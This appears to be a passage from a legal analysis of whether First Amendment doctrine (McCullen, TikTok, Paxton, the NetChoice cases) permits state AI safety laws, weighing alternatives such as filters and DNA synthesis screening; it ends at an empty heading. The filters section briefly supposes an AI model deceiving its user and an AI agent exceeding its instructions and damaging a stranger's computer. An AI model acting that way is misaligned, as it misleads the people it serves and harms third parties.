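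Roberts concluded in McCullen that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail to achieve its interests, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". This probably means that the state must show a real loss of protection and cannot rely on convenience for the police. Read literally, the test would be stricter in one respect than strict scrutiny. Under Ashcroft, the government wins by proving that the alternative is less effective, whereas here it would have to prove that the alternative would fail, and a tool that worked 90% as well might not count as a failure. Roberts probably didn't mean this, since he also repeated Ward's statement that a content-neutral law need not be the least restrictive option.

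He also distinguished an earlier case, Burson v. Freeman (1992), in which the Court had upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of polling places. Voter intimidation is hard to detect, and state law generally kept police away from the polls, so prosecuting offenders would have missed a lot of it. Obstruction at a clinic happens in full view, and in Boston the police were already there, sometimes with video cameras. An AI regulator would want to show that its case resembles Burson, because someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack at home is much harder to catch than a protester who blocks a door.

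### TikTok and age checks

The Court was more deferential in January 2025, when it decided TikTok v. Garland. It upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless the app's Chinese parent company sold it. TikTok proposed milder ways to keep American users' data from China, including disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and a security agreement with the government. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected these proposals in a paragraph. It repeated the rule from Ward and wrote that the government has latitude in choosing how to solve a content-neutral problem. It distinguished McCullen on the ground that the government in TikTok's case had not ignored milder approaches already proven effective.

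That distinction matters a great deal for untried alternatives. In Playboy, the government lost because of a proposed alternative, a publicity campaign, that nobody had ever run. Under TikTok, a challenger who proposes something new has a much weaker argument than one who can show that the proposed alternative works elsewhere.

Paxton, decided five months later, concerned a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if at least a third of their content is harmful to minors, according to the Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* reports that the trial judge, David Ezra, had ruled against Texas partly because he found "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children. That finding could have decided the case under strict scrutiny, but the Supreme Court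 applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three.

Justice Clarence Thomas based his argument for the lower standard on the state's power to keep minors from material that is obscene for them. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of using it, and that a website cannot tell a child from an adult without some proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, but in his view they have no right to see it without proving their age. He therefore considered the burden on them incidental, like the burden on O'Brien, who could not burn his draft card but could still protest.

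Thomas also worried that applying strict scrutiny here would endanger the age checks that shops have long carried out, because he described the test as fatal to a law except in truly extraordinary circumstances. By his count, the Supreme Court had held only once that a law restricting speech triggered strict scrutiny and survived it. That case, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), concerned a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations, and the justices deferred to the executive branch's view of the facts on national security. A state attorney general defending an AI law might cite Holder but could not count on the same deference, because foreign affairs and national security are mainly federal matters.

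Thomas distinguished Playboy and Ashcroft by treating the laws in both cases as bans. The daytime rule in Playboy had kept the programmes from adults as well as children. The law in Ashcroft made age checks only a defence, so prosecutors could charge a site that had checked every visitor, and the site would have to raise that defence itself. Under the Texas law, the state must prove that a site failed to check. Thomas added that both sides in Ashcroft had accepted strict scrutiny, so the Court had not needed to decide whether it applied.

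Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the ordinary rules settled the question because the Texas law made it harder for adults to see speech that is protected for them, and did so because of the speech's content. "Case closed," she wrote, as quoted in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* (Howe, 2025). She also pointed to the discussion in *Playboy* of burdens lighter than a ban, but Thomas dismissed that discussion as unnecessary to the *Playboy* decision. The Cato Institute likewise criticises the ruling for allowing burdens and bans to face different levels of scrutiny.

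Even in dissent, Kagan accepted that Texas's law "might well pass the strict-scrutiny test" (excerpted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Justices*, 2025). Everyone agreed that protecting children was a compelling interest, and Texas might have been right that it had no less restrictive way to do it, but she wanted Texas to prove this. The majority did not require that proof because, as the Federalist Society notes in its summary, a law can pass intermediate scrutiny without using the least restrictive means available. The majority also allowed Texas to begin with sites that carry a lot of sexual content and leave out search engines. This would help a state that regulates only the largest AI models.

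### How much the state must prove

A state's lawyers would rely on Ward, TikTok and Paxton for one reading of the test, and a developer's lawyers would rely on McCullen for another.

| Issue | Deferential reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | It would achieve its goal less effectively without the law | Measures that burden substantially less speech would fail |
| Existing laws the state has not enforced | Carry little weight | Count heavily against the state |
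| Methods used in other places | Matter if they have already proved effective | The state should show that it considered them |
| Untried alternatives | Carry little weight | Matter if they appear capable of working |
| Convenience for the regulator | May be part of a reasonable choice | Not enough |

The facts explain some of the difference. The bandshell rule and the Texas age check left people able to perform or to view the material, while the buffer zones prevented the quiet conversations that McCullen had come for. Massachusetts had also neglected laws already on its books. If this explains the cases, courts will look harder at alternatives when a law's burden is heavy and the state has tools it hasn't used. But this doesn't fit TikTok very well, since losing an entire platform is a heavy burden. The court may have deferred there because of national security, and a state could not be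 sure of the same deference.

### Securing model weights

A state could require frontier developers to protect unreleased model weights from theft by limiting who can copy them and testing the defences every year. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow their own policies for protecting these weights, but this hypothetical law would set the requirements itself. If it covered only weights that the developer wants to keep private, it would hardly burden speech. A court might then apply rational-basis review and never consider less restrictive alternatives.

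Even under intermediate scrutiny, the state should win on either reading. The duty satisfies the deferential reading because theft would be easier without it. On the demanding reading, the developer has to propose an alternative that burdens substantially less speech. It could suggest prosecuting thieves, but the duty burdens almost no speech, so it would be difficult for any alternative to burden substantially less. The state could add that prosecution usually starts after the thief has the weights.

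The answer changes if the law also covers weights that a developer wants to publish. A rule that nobody outside the company may copy the weights would then ban open weights. In his O'Brien concurrence, Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a speaker might still have a claim if an incidental restriction entirely cut them off from a significant audience they had no other lawful way to reach. An open-weights developer could try this argument, though the state would reply that people can still use the model on the developer's own servers. The simplest solution is for the legislature to exempt weights that the developer has lawfully decided to release.

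### Banning dangerous releases

A ban on releasing any model that gives usable help with a mass-casualty weapon is much harder to defend. If a court accepts the state's claim that the ban is content-neutral and applies the deferential reading, the state can probably show that some attacks would be easier without the ban. It must still address Ward's handbill example, because most people would use the model for purposes unrelated to weapons, and the ban stops those uses too.

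The state's best answer is that it cannot separate the harmless uses from the dangerous one, because both depend on the same weights. This is fairly convincing for open weights, since users can modify a downloaded model and may remove its safeguards. It is less convincing for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can try to refuse dangerous requests and answer the rest. A ban that lets a developer release the model once it has effective safeguards would therefore fit the state's goal much better. The early draft of SB 1047 offered developers a similar option.

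On the demanding reading, the state also has to explain why prosecuting would-be attackers would fail, and it may have no prosecutions to cite. The lack of prosecutions was damning in McCullen because Massachusetts said that people were routinely breaking the law. Very few people attempt mass-casualty attacks, so here it might only mean that there was nobody to prosecute. But then the developer can argue that the state has not shown much of a problem, as the challengers in McCullen could about crowding at most clinics. The state would need evidence that the capability is real and that police would often miss an attempt until it was too late.

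### When the content-based label matters

McCullen gives two signs that a law is content-based: officials have to examine what somebody said to decide whether they broke it, or the government is worried about how listeners will react to the speech. Similarly, intermediate scrutiny under O'Brien does not cover laws that restrict conduct because the government thinks the message itself is harmful.

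The security duty shows neither sign, since an inspector can check who has access to the weights without reading anything the model writes. The release ban arguably shows both. To enforce it, an official might ask the model how to make a nerve agent and judge the answer, and the harm comes from someone reading that answer and acting on it. Salib and his co-authors would still call this a rule about capabilities. If a court disagrees, the ban faces strict scrutiny, and the 10 extra attacks that could justify it under Ward no longer help.

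The table gives the likely results. They are predictions from the reasoning in these cases.

| Law | Content-neutral, deferential reading | Content-neutral, demanding reading | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty for private weights | State wins | State wins | State probably wins if prosecution comes too late to recover the weights |
| Release ban with no exception for safeguards | State has a fair chance for open weights, less for hosted models | State probably loses without strong evidence | State probably loses |
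| Release ban that permits models with effective safeguards | State probably wins | Depends on evidence that prosecution would fail | State loses if milder measures work as well |

A legislature can reduce the risk by choosing which capabilities trigger the ban. If the trigger is a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack by itself, an official can test whether the model broke into a practice network and need not judge anything it said. A state could put the cyberattack rule in a separate section, so that it might survive even if a court struck down the weapons rule.

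The state could also cite Paxton to defend the weapons rule. The Texas law received intermediate scrutiny, even though it singled out sexual content, because it aimed at speech that minors have no right to receive. Speech integral to criminal conduct is also unprotected, and that category may include instructions given to someone planning an attack, though not the same chemistry explained to a student. But the Texas law allowed adults access once they proved their age, while a release ban denies access to everyone, so it looks more like the laws in Playboy and Ashcroft as Thomas described them. A rule requiring developers to check a user's identity and credentials before a model gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens would be closer to the Texas law, because legitimate researchers could still get that help.

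## Alternatives courts have named against platform laws

Since 2023, lower courts have applied these tests to many state laws meant to protect children online. The usual challenger is NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Most of the rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the lawsuit continues. A judge deciding whether to grant one has to predict who will win, often before either side has gathered much evidence.

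### Filters, education and criminal law

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 applies to online businesses that children are likely to use. Before launching a service, a business had to write a report on the risks to children, including whether the design could expose them to harmful or "potentially harmful" content. It also had to make a plan, with a timetable, to reduce those risks.

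In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel rejected the state's argument that this duty concerned data management and not speech. The state gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material on the subject because the service profiles its users. The panel replied that a business could not call this a risk without deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful, and could not reduce the risk without deciding what to block. It applied strict scrutiny because the duty compelled businesses to give opinions on controversial subjects and to censor on the state's behalf.

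The judges then wrote that California could "easily" have used less restrictive means, and named three:

- giving companies incentives to offer voluntary content filters or application blockers;
- teaching children and parents why these tools matter;
- relying on existing criminal laws against related conduct.

California also claimed the goal of making companies examine their own products before children got hurt. The judges suggested pursuing that goal through a disclosure duty that defined risky designs and data practices without referring to content.

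The Ninth Circuit covered its three alternatives in one sentence and cited no evidence that any of them would work as well as the reports. Judge Reed, by contrast, had test results for filters when he ruled on COPA. The Ninth Circuit's suggestion about criminal law is the weakest of the three, because the state wanted to stop services from pushing material such as self-harm videos to children, and much of that material is legal.

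Relying on existing laws is also the only one of the three alternatives that requires no new state action. Incentives and education resemble the new government support for filters that Justice Kennedy had in mind in Ashcroft. In McCullen, the Court faulted Massachusetts for not using its existing laws, but the Ninth Circuit did not find that California had neglected its own.

Still, the duty would probably have failed whichever alternatives the judges had listed, because the state bore the burden of proof and the judges had other reasons to think the law fitted its goals badly. The duty covered online mental health resources, reporting on school shootings and teenagers' posts about being rejected by a college. Its wording was too general to help a business identify designs that harm children. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, which lightened the burden on businesses,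 but the judges noted that this also made the reports less useful for informing the public.

### How Moody postpones the question

NetChoice wanted the courts to block the rest of the California act. The Supreme Court had made that far harder a month earlier in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate content.

A challenger can ask a court to strike down a law for everyone (a facial challenge) or only to protect the challenger in its own situation (an as-applied challenge). Under Moody, a court hearing a facial challenge must first determine everything the law regulates and whom it covers. It then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and it can strike down the law only if they substantially outweigh the lawful ones. Less restrictive alternatives matter at this second step, where the court applies strict or intermediate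 scrutiny. If the challenger hasn't shown what the law covers, the court may never reach that step.

The risk reports were an exception because they raised the same problem for every business that had to write one. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against most of the act's other provisions and told the trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, to reconsider them.

Freeman blocked the entire act a second time. She held that its definition of a service "likely to be accessed by children" made the whole act content-based. In her view, the act failed strict scrutiny, partly because California could protect children through "vigorous enforcement of existing, less restrictive regulations".

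The same three appeals judges overturned most of her order in March 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, without deciding whether better enforcement would work. The act covers any business with enough users who are children, whatever it publishes. The state suggested these businesses might include Lyft, StubHub and Venmo. NetChoice had argued mainly about companies that publish content, so the court could not weigh the unconstitutional applications against the rest.

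Freeman had also blocked a rule about estimating users' ages, partly because the state offered no evidence that milder measures would fail. The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction too, observing that a business could avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections meant for children. The judges kept the block on two other sets of rules, covering children's data and manipulative interface designs, because phrases such as "materially detrimental" were too vague.

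The ruling took formal effect on April 3, 2026, and many of the act's provisions are now in force, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). The risk-report requirement remains blocked. The 2024 ruling that listed alternatives is still the only appellate ruling on them in the case, more than three years after NetChoice sued.

### Rulings on other laws

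In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a different California law, SB 976, on addictive social media. One provision required default settings for minors that hid the number of likes and shares on a post. The court treated this provision as content-based, applied strict scrutiny and found that it was not the least restrictive way to protect minors. According to Project DISCO, an industry blog, the court again named voluntary filters, giving the example of encouraging websites to use them as a milder measure.

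Another provision of SB 976 set minors' accounts to private mode by default. It survived under only intermediate scrutiny, although parents could presumably make an account private themselves, much as they could install a filter.

Florida won under the same standard. Its law, HB 3, bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It covers only platforms with allegedly addictive features, and only if at least 10% of their users under 16 average at least two hours a day on them, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. A trial judge blocked the law in June 2025. That November, at the state's request, a divided Eleventh Circuit panel allowed Florida to enforce it during the appeal in *NetChoice v. Uthmeier* (2025), as PYMNTS reported. In October 2026 a panel overturned the injunction 3-0, according to CBS News' *Appeals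 court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the law was "likely constitutional as applied to CCIA's members", referring to a second trade group in the case (quoted in Biometric Update's *Florida can continue to enforce age-based restrictions on social media*).

Parental consent is an obvious milder alternative to Florida's ban, since the same law accepts it at 14. A challenger could ask why consent is not enough at 13. Under strict scrutiny, Florida would have had to prove that consent works less well for younger children, but the law faced only intermediate scrutiny.

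In April 2025, a trial judge permanently blocked Ohio's law requiring parental consent for younger social media users. The Sixth Circuit lifted the block in June 2026. Judge Eric Clay called the consent requirement "a marginal burden that precisely targets" children's unsupervised agreement to platforms' terms, according to Biometric Update's *Court lifts block on Ohio's age assurance law for social media*. NetChoice had argued that parents, not the state, should make the first decision.

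Georgia and Mississippi benefited from Moody. CBS News' *Appeals court removes injunction blocking Georgia's social media age verification law* reports that the Eleventh Circuit lifted the injunction against Georgia's age-check and consent law in October 2026. The judges noted that some covered platforms, such as X and Reddit, host pornography, which the First Amendment does not protect for minors. NetChoice therefore could not assume that every application of the law restricted protected speech, and it had not supplied a full list of its members that the law covered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *NetChoice v. Carr* describes the education about social media that the statute also added. Georgia thus adopted one of the Ninth Circuit's suggested alternatives alongside its restrictions.

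The Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an injunction against Mississippi's law because the trial judge had not done the factual analysis that Moody requires. Broadband Breakfast's *Mississippi Online Age Verification Law Sent Back to Lower Court for Review* (2025) notes that the appeals court declined to say whether the law was constitutional. The trial judge blocked the law again, but another ruling in July 2025 let it take effect, according to Payne's *Court rules Mississippi's social media age verification law can go into effect*.

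Texas's HB 18 required social media companies to keep known minors from seeing material that promotes self-harm and substance abuse, among other things. A trial judge held that this requirement failed strict scrutiny because it was overbroad, overly restrictive and underinclusive. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit kept the injunction on a different ground. It held that Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post, overrides a state duty to filter those posts. Courts normally decide such statutory questions before constitutional ones, so the Fifth Circuit left the constitutional question open and did not consider less restrictive alternatives.

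Arkansas and Louisiana are the main exceptions to the states' recent success. In 2025 a trial judge in Arkansas held that the state's law was content-based because its coverage depended on whether people mainly used a platform to interact socially. AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* lists Louisiana among the states against which NetChoice has won injunctions. When Ohio won in June 2026, NetChoice was still citing Arkansas and Louisiana as states where courts had blocked such laws.

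| Law and ruling | Scrutiny | Alternatives and evidence about them | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk reports, Ninth Circuit 2024 | Strict | Filters, education, criminal law, content-free disclosure; no evidence cited | Blocked |
| California design code, trial judge's second order | Strict | Enforcing existing regulations; no evidence in the Ninth Circuit's account | Mostly overturned |
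| California design code, Ninth Circuit 2026 | Not decided | Not reached | Many provisions in force |
| California like counts, Ninth Circuit 2025 | Strict | Voluntary filters; no evidence in Project DISCO's account | Likely unconstitutional for NetChoice's members |
| California private mode, Ninth Circuit 2025 | Intermediate | None in Project DISCO's account | Survived |
| Mississippi age checks and consent, Fifth Circuit 2025 | Not decided | Not reached | Took effect in July 2025 |
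| Texas filtering duty, Fifth Circuit 2026 | Strict at trial, not decided on appeal | Not reached on appeal | Blocked under Section 230 |
| Ohio parental consent, Sixth Circuit 2026 | Burden called "marginal" | None in press reports | Block lifted |
| Georgia age checks and consent, Eleventh Circuit 2026 | Facial challenge failed on the record | None in press reports | Block lifted |
| Florida account ban, Eleventh Circuit 2026 | Intermediate | None in press reports | In force |

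### Listing an alternative and testing it

In the three rulings that named alternatives, the courts seem to have listed them without testing them. Two rulings relied at least partly on existing laws as alternatives. All three applied strict scrutiny, which puts the burden of proof on the state, so the courts could rule against the state without deciding how well the alternatives worked.

These courts also ruled early in the litigation. In the COPA litigation, detailed evidence about filters came only at trial. A full trial over one of these state laws might produce similar evidence, and it could favour the state by showing, for instance, that few parents use the voluntary tools. A court following Playboy would still ask whether better publicity could change that.

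So far, the standard of scrutiny has mattered more than the quality of the alternative. The like-count and private-mode rules were in the same statute and protected the same children, but only the like-count rule had to be the least restrictive means. The form of the challenge has also mattered. NetChoice's broad challenges to the California and Georgia laws failed because it had not shown everything the laws covered. The like-count and Florida rulings concerned the challengers' own members, and in both the court considered whether the law was well tailored.

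### What carries over to AI developers

Moody should be less of an obstacle to a frontier developer than it was to NetChoice, which had to account for ride-hailing, ticketing and payment services that its members might not run. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to large frontier developers, so a challenger could describe how the law affects nearly all of them. Each of them must publish a safety framework, much as every business covered by the design code had to write risk reports. A single developer could also bring an as-applied challenge. A court might therefore reach the question of alternatives sooner than courts have in most of the platform cases.

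A developer would find it harder to get a whole AI statute struck down, because a duty to publish a framework and a duty to secure unreleased weights raise different questions. A successful challenge to the first would not settle the second.

Users might have difficulty suing at all. In the Texas case, students and others feared that platforms would respond to HB 18 by removing lawful posts about topics such as bullying and bipolar disorder. The Fifth Circuit found this fear too speculative, even though a YouTube executive had said the company "may need" to take an overinclusive approach. A person who fears that a safety law will lead a developer to make its model refuse more questions could face the same objection. This would limit the practical value of Barthold's argument that the public has a right to receive AI outputs, unless a developer raises the argument in court.

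The platform cases also help a state define which companies its law covers. Several trial judges found laws content-based because they applied to sites for social interaction but exempted sites for news, sports or shopping. The Ninth Circuit was more receptive to a test based on how many children use a service, which a company can apply using audience data. A threshold of training compute is similar, since nobody has to read a model's outputs to apply it. But the duties a law imposes can still depend on content. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit said that a duty to report "certain types of risks" might be acceptable, but that California's reports were a problem because they concerned exposure to disfavoured speech. On that reasoning, requiring a report on whether a model can break into computer networks is legally safer than requiring one on whether it gives harmful answers.

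Some of these alternatives apply to AI safety laws more readily than others. A developer challenging almost any AI safety mandate can propose criminal law, better enforcement of existing regulations or a narrower disclosure duty. But the Ninth Circuit's recommendation of filters and education depended on the assumption that a parent would use them on a child's behalf. That assumption holds reasonably well for a law about children and AI companions, since a parent can choose the device, switch on the controls and take the phone away. An adult who wants help with a biological weapon has no one in that role and is unlikely to install a filter to restrict himself.

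## Filters and other protections at the receiving end

Receiving-end controls are protections applied by the listener, the user or a potential victim rather than by the source of the speech. In Ashcroft, the Supreme Court preferred filters to COPA partly because filters restrict speech "at the receiving end" and leave it available to everyone else. Justice Stevens wrote in a concurrence that he was uneasy about using criminal law to back up adults' supervision of children.

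Controls at the receiving end suited pornography because the household that could block the material was also where the harm occurred. The AI misuse that most worries legislatures causes third-party harm, which falls on someone who is neither the speaker nor the listener. A person who asks a model for help with a nerve agent wants the answer, so he will not block it, and the people he intends to poison cannot block it because they never see it.

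### Filters that users control

A developer could still argue that the state should promote filters for AI users, as Congress could have done for parents. The argument needs four premises:

1. Users can run software that blocks dangerous output.
2. The software burdens less speech than a duty on developers, because people who don't want it can leave it off.
3. The people who would receive the output, or others with authority over them, want to block it.
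4. Blocking it for those people protects everyone the state is trying to protect.

The first two premises are reasonable if "filter" means something the user controls. AI developers also use the word for software on their own servers that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A law requiring developers to run such software would restrict speech at the source, because the user couldn't turn it off.

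The third premise is false for a would-be attacker, and a publicity campaign like the one proposed in *Playboy* won't persuade him to block the help he asked for.

The fourth premise also fails, because filters that only some people use can protect children but would do little to stop attackers. A filter in one home protects the children there whatever the neighbours do, so filters in half of homes protect roughly half of the children. But if 99% of AI users ran a filter against weapons advice, the public would be hardly any safer, because the attackers would be among the other 1%.

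### Harder cases

A teenager who asks a chatbot about methods of suicide is both the recipient of the answer and the potential victim. A parent can run the filter, much as in Ashcroft. An adult in crisis can switch it off. Some adults might set a block in advance that takes several days to remove, as some gamblers bar themselves from casinos, but that would help only people who foresee the danger. A state might therefore show that user-side filters are inadequate for adults, but it would also have to defend overriding adults' choices. The issue matters more for laws on chatbots and companions than for SB 53, which covers only much larger harms.

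A user whom a model deceives is closer to an unwilling listener. He doesn't want the deception and would choose to block it, so all four premises could hold if he is the only person at risk. But deception is harder to detect than pornography, which filtering software can often recognise from the page alone. To recognise a false claim, the software may need information from other sources. A second model from another company could check the first model's claims, and under strict scrutiny the state would have to show that this works less well than its own rule.

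Similar reasoning applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The user presumably wants the agent to stay within them and can limit its access to files and networks. But if the agent damages a stranger's computer, the user may bear little of the loss and so may not take enough care.

Employers can impose filters on people who don't want them. A virology laboratory could stop its staff from using work accounts to ask about making a virus more dangerous, and could keep logs of what they ask. This might stop an employee from misusing the laboratory's special access to a model, but it wouldn't cover the employee's personal account.

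When a model's weights are open, the person who runs the model also controls its safeguards. Even a filter that the developer supplies with the weights becomes a user-side filter, which an attacker may be able to remove. The developer therefore can't rely on it as an alternative to restricting the release.

User-side filtering is a serious alternative only where the user, or someone in charge of the user, wants to avoid the harm. A state should have little trouble showing that such filtering fails against people who deliberately misuse AI for weapons or cyberattacks.

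### Stopping the attack outside the model

Salib argues that effective safety rules must limit dangerous outputs well before they cause catastrophic harm. This is a good objection to user-side filters, but it doesn't show that the law must restrict the output itself. An attacker still has to turn an answer into a weapon or an intrusion, and other people can intervene at that stage. DNA suppliers can refuse an order, software companies can fix a flaw, and hospitals can prepare for an attack. None of these measures limits what a model may output, so a court would probably accept that they are less restrictive, and the dispute would be about whether they work.

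DNA synthesis screening is the most developed example. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which build the requested sequence. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the think tank Institute for Progress, compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other points of control in the making of a biological weapon and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows the supplier who the customer is and what they want.

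Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes how suppliers screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Checking customers used to be the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy.

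### The law on synthesis screening in 2026

American screening rules began in 2010 as voluntary guidance, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2023 executive order tied screening to federal research funding, but another order in 2025 left those rules in doubt. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a replacement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

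Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

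The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy still does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

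The European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening as a security provision, although most of the package is deregulatory. The United Kingdom has made mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. In June 2026, IFP wrote that governments had not yet put mandates into effect.

The gaps in American law don't rule out screening as an alternative, because a funding condition is the kind of government incentive that counted in Ashcroft. Congress could also require screening. So could California, where Assembly Bill 1864 sought requirements similar to those in the Senate bill. Gammack supports national rules because an attacker could buy from a supplier in another state.

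### What the tests found

An estimated 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the AI policy group ARI. This overall figure may make coverage look better than it is, because an attacker needs only one supplier that will accept his order.

IFP modelled this problem with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In their model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% barely reduces risk, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60%. IFP therefore wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen. ARI's estimate can't show whether suppliers have met that target, because it counts orders and the target counts companies.

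The model also assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers screen, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks one supplier at random will fail 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knows which 20 don't screen can succeed every time. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The new federal policy may make it easier to identify those that don't, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers may be able to find out too.

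Red-team studies, in which researchers pose as dangerous customers, give the state more direct evidence. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies support the general finding.

Better coverage won't help if the software misses the sequence. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* tested whether screening tools could recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look unfamiliar. Not every tool could do so reliably, and the researchers then reported patches. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in Science that found the same kind of flaw. That study was done on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Suppliers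 had fixes before it was published.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that tools that check each piece of DNA separately can also miss a dangerous sequence spread across one order, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports. Their new algorithm evaluates the whole order. In their test set, it separated every disguised sequence from the safe ones without a false alarm, though real orders will probably be harder to screen.

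These fixes matter legally because, as Ashcroft shows, a court may want current evidence. A state that relied on the 2025 flaw would have to show that the repaired tools still miss too much. But it could cite *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that champions screening. They write that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces have made gene-length screening "insufficient as a standalone safeguard". They expect better tools to help, but accept that screening might become less robust than they had hoped.

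Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins identifies two gaps that better software wouldn't close (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by Science). The new policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

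### Patching and stronger infrastructure

For cyberattacks, the comparable defences are faster patching and infrastructure that is harder to break. If a hospital has already patched a flaw in its software, an attack that relies on that flaw fails, whichever model the attacker used. A state could pay for updates at hospitals and water utilities, set deadlines for installing them and require backups.

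A patch protects a hospital only after someone finds the flaw, writes the fix and installs it. Some old equipment no longer receives updates, and an operator may be unable to stop an essential machine to install one. Stronger passwords, separate networks and backups can still limit the damage, though they won't prevent every attack.

A developer could add that capable models also help defenders find flaws, so banning their release might slow patching. The state could reply by letting defenders use a model before the public does. The developer would still have to withhold the model from everyone else for a time, so this version of the defence partly depends on a restriction at the source.

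Congress has considered narrower protections in two pairs of bills from September 2026, which would direct federal agencies to protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data as critical infrastructure (Legal 500, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). One would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and execute a work plan. A developer could cite these bills as evidence that stronger defences are possible, but they have produced no results that a court could compare with those of an AI safety mandate.

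### Could these defences match a duty on developers?

The answer depends on the harm. None of the tests above compares an outside defence with a duty on AI developers, so the last column contains inferences.

| Harm | Defence outside the model | Could it match a developer-side duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Virus built from synthetic DNA | Screening of orders and customers | Plausibly, if most suppliers screen well |
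| Pathogen obtained without synthetic DNA | Vaccines and hospital preparedness | Less likely, since they mostly limit harm after exposure |
| Chemical or nuclear weapon | Controls on materials | Depends on the material; DNA screening does not help |
| Attack through a known software flaw | Faster patching | Plausibly, where operators can install the fix |
| Attack through an unknown flaw | Separate networks and backups | Probably only in part |

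For viruses built from synthetic DNA, a developer has a strong argument from Ashcroft. Like a filter that blocks foreign pages, screening DNA orders can stop an attacker who used a foreign model, an old open-weights model or no AI at all, while a state's safety mandate affects only the models it covers. The state can answer that DNA suppliers are also spread across countries. According to IFP, 25% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States and 33% are in China. But American rules have some influence abroad, and IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for American grants.

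The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have also signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement for screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support suggests screening is a serious proposal, but it doesn't mean they consider it a replacement for safeguards on models. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists filters on biological AI tools and checks before DNA synthesis as parts of one layered defence.

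A state could defend its mandate under Ward as one of several layers of protection. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to prove that the mandate prevents more attacks than screening could with wider coverage, better software and proper enforcement.

Useful evidence would include recent red-team results showing how many dangerous DNA orders still succeed, and tests of how much a model helps someone who already has the DNA. The developer's case for screening is much stronger if getting the DNA is still the main obstacle. If the model helps mainly after that, for example in fixing failed experiments, it can still help anyone who gets past even good screening.

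## Prosecuting people who misuse AI

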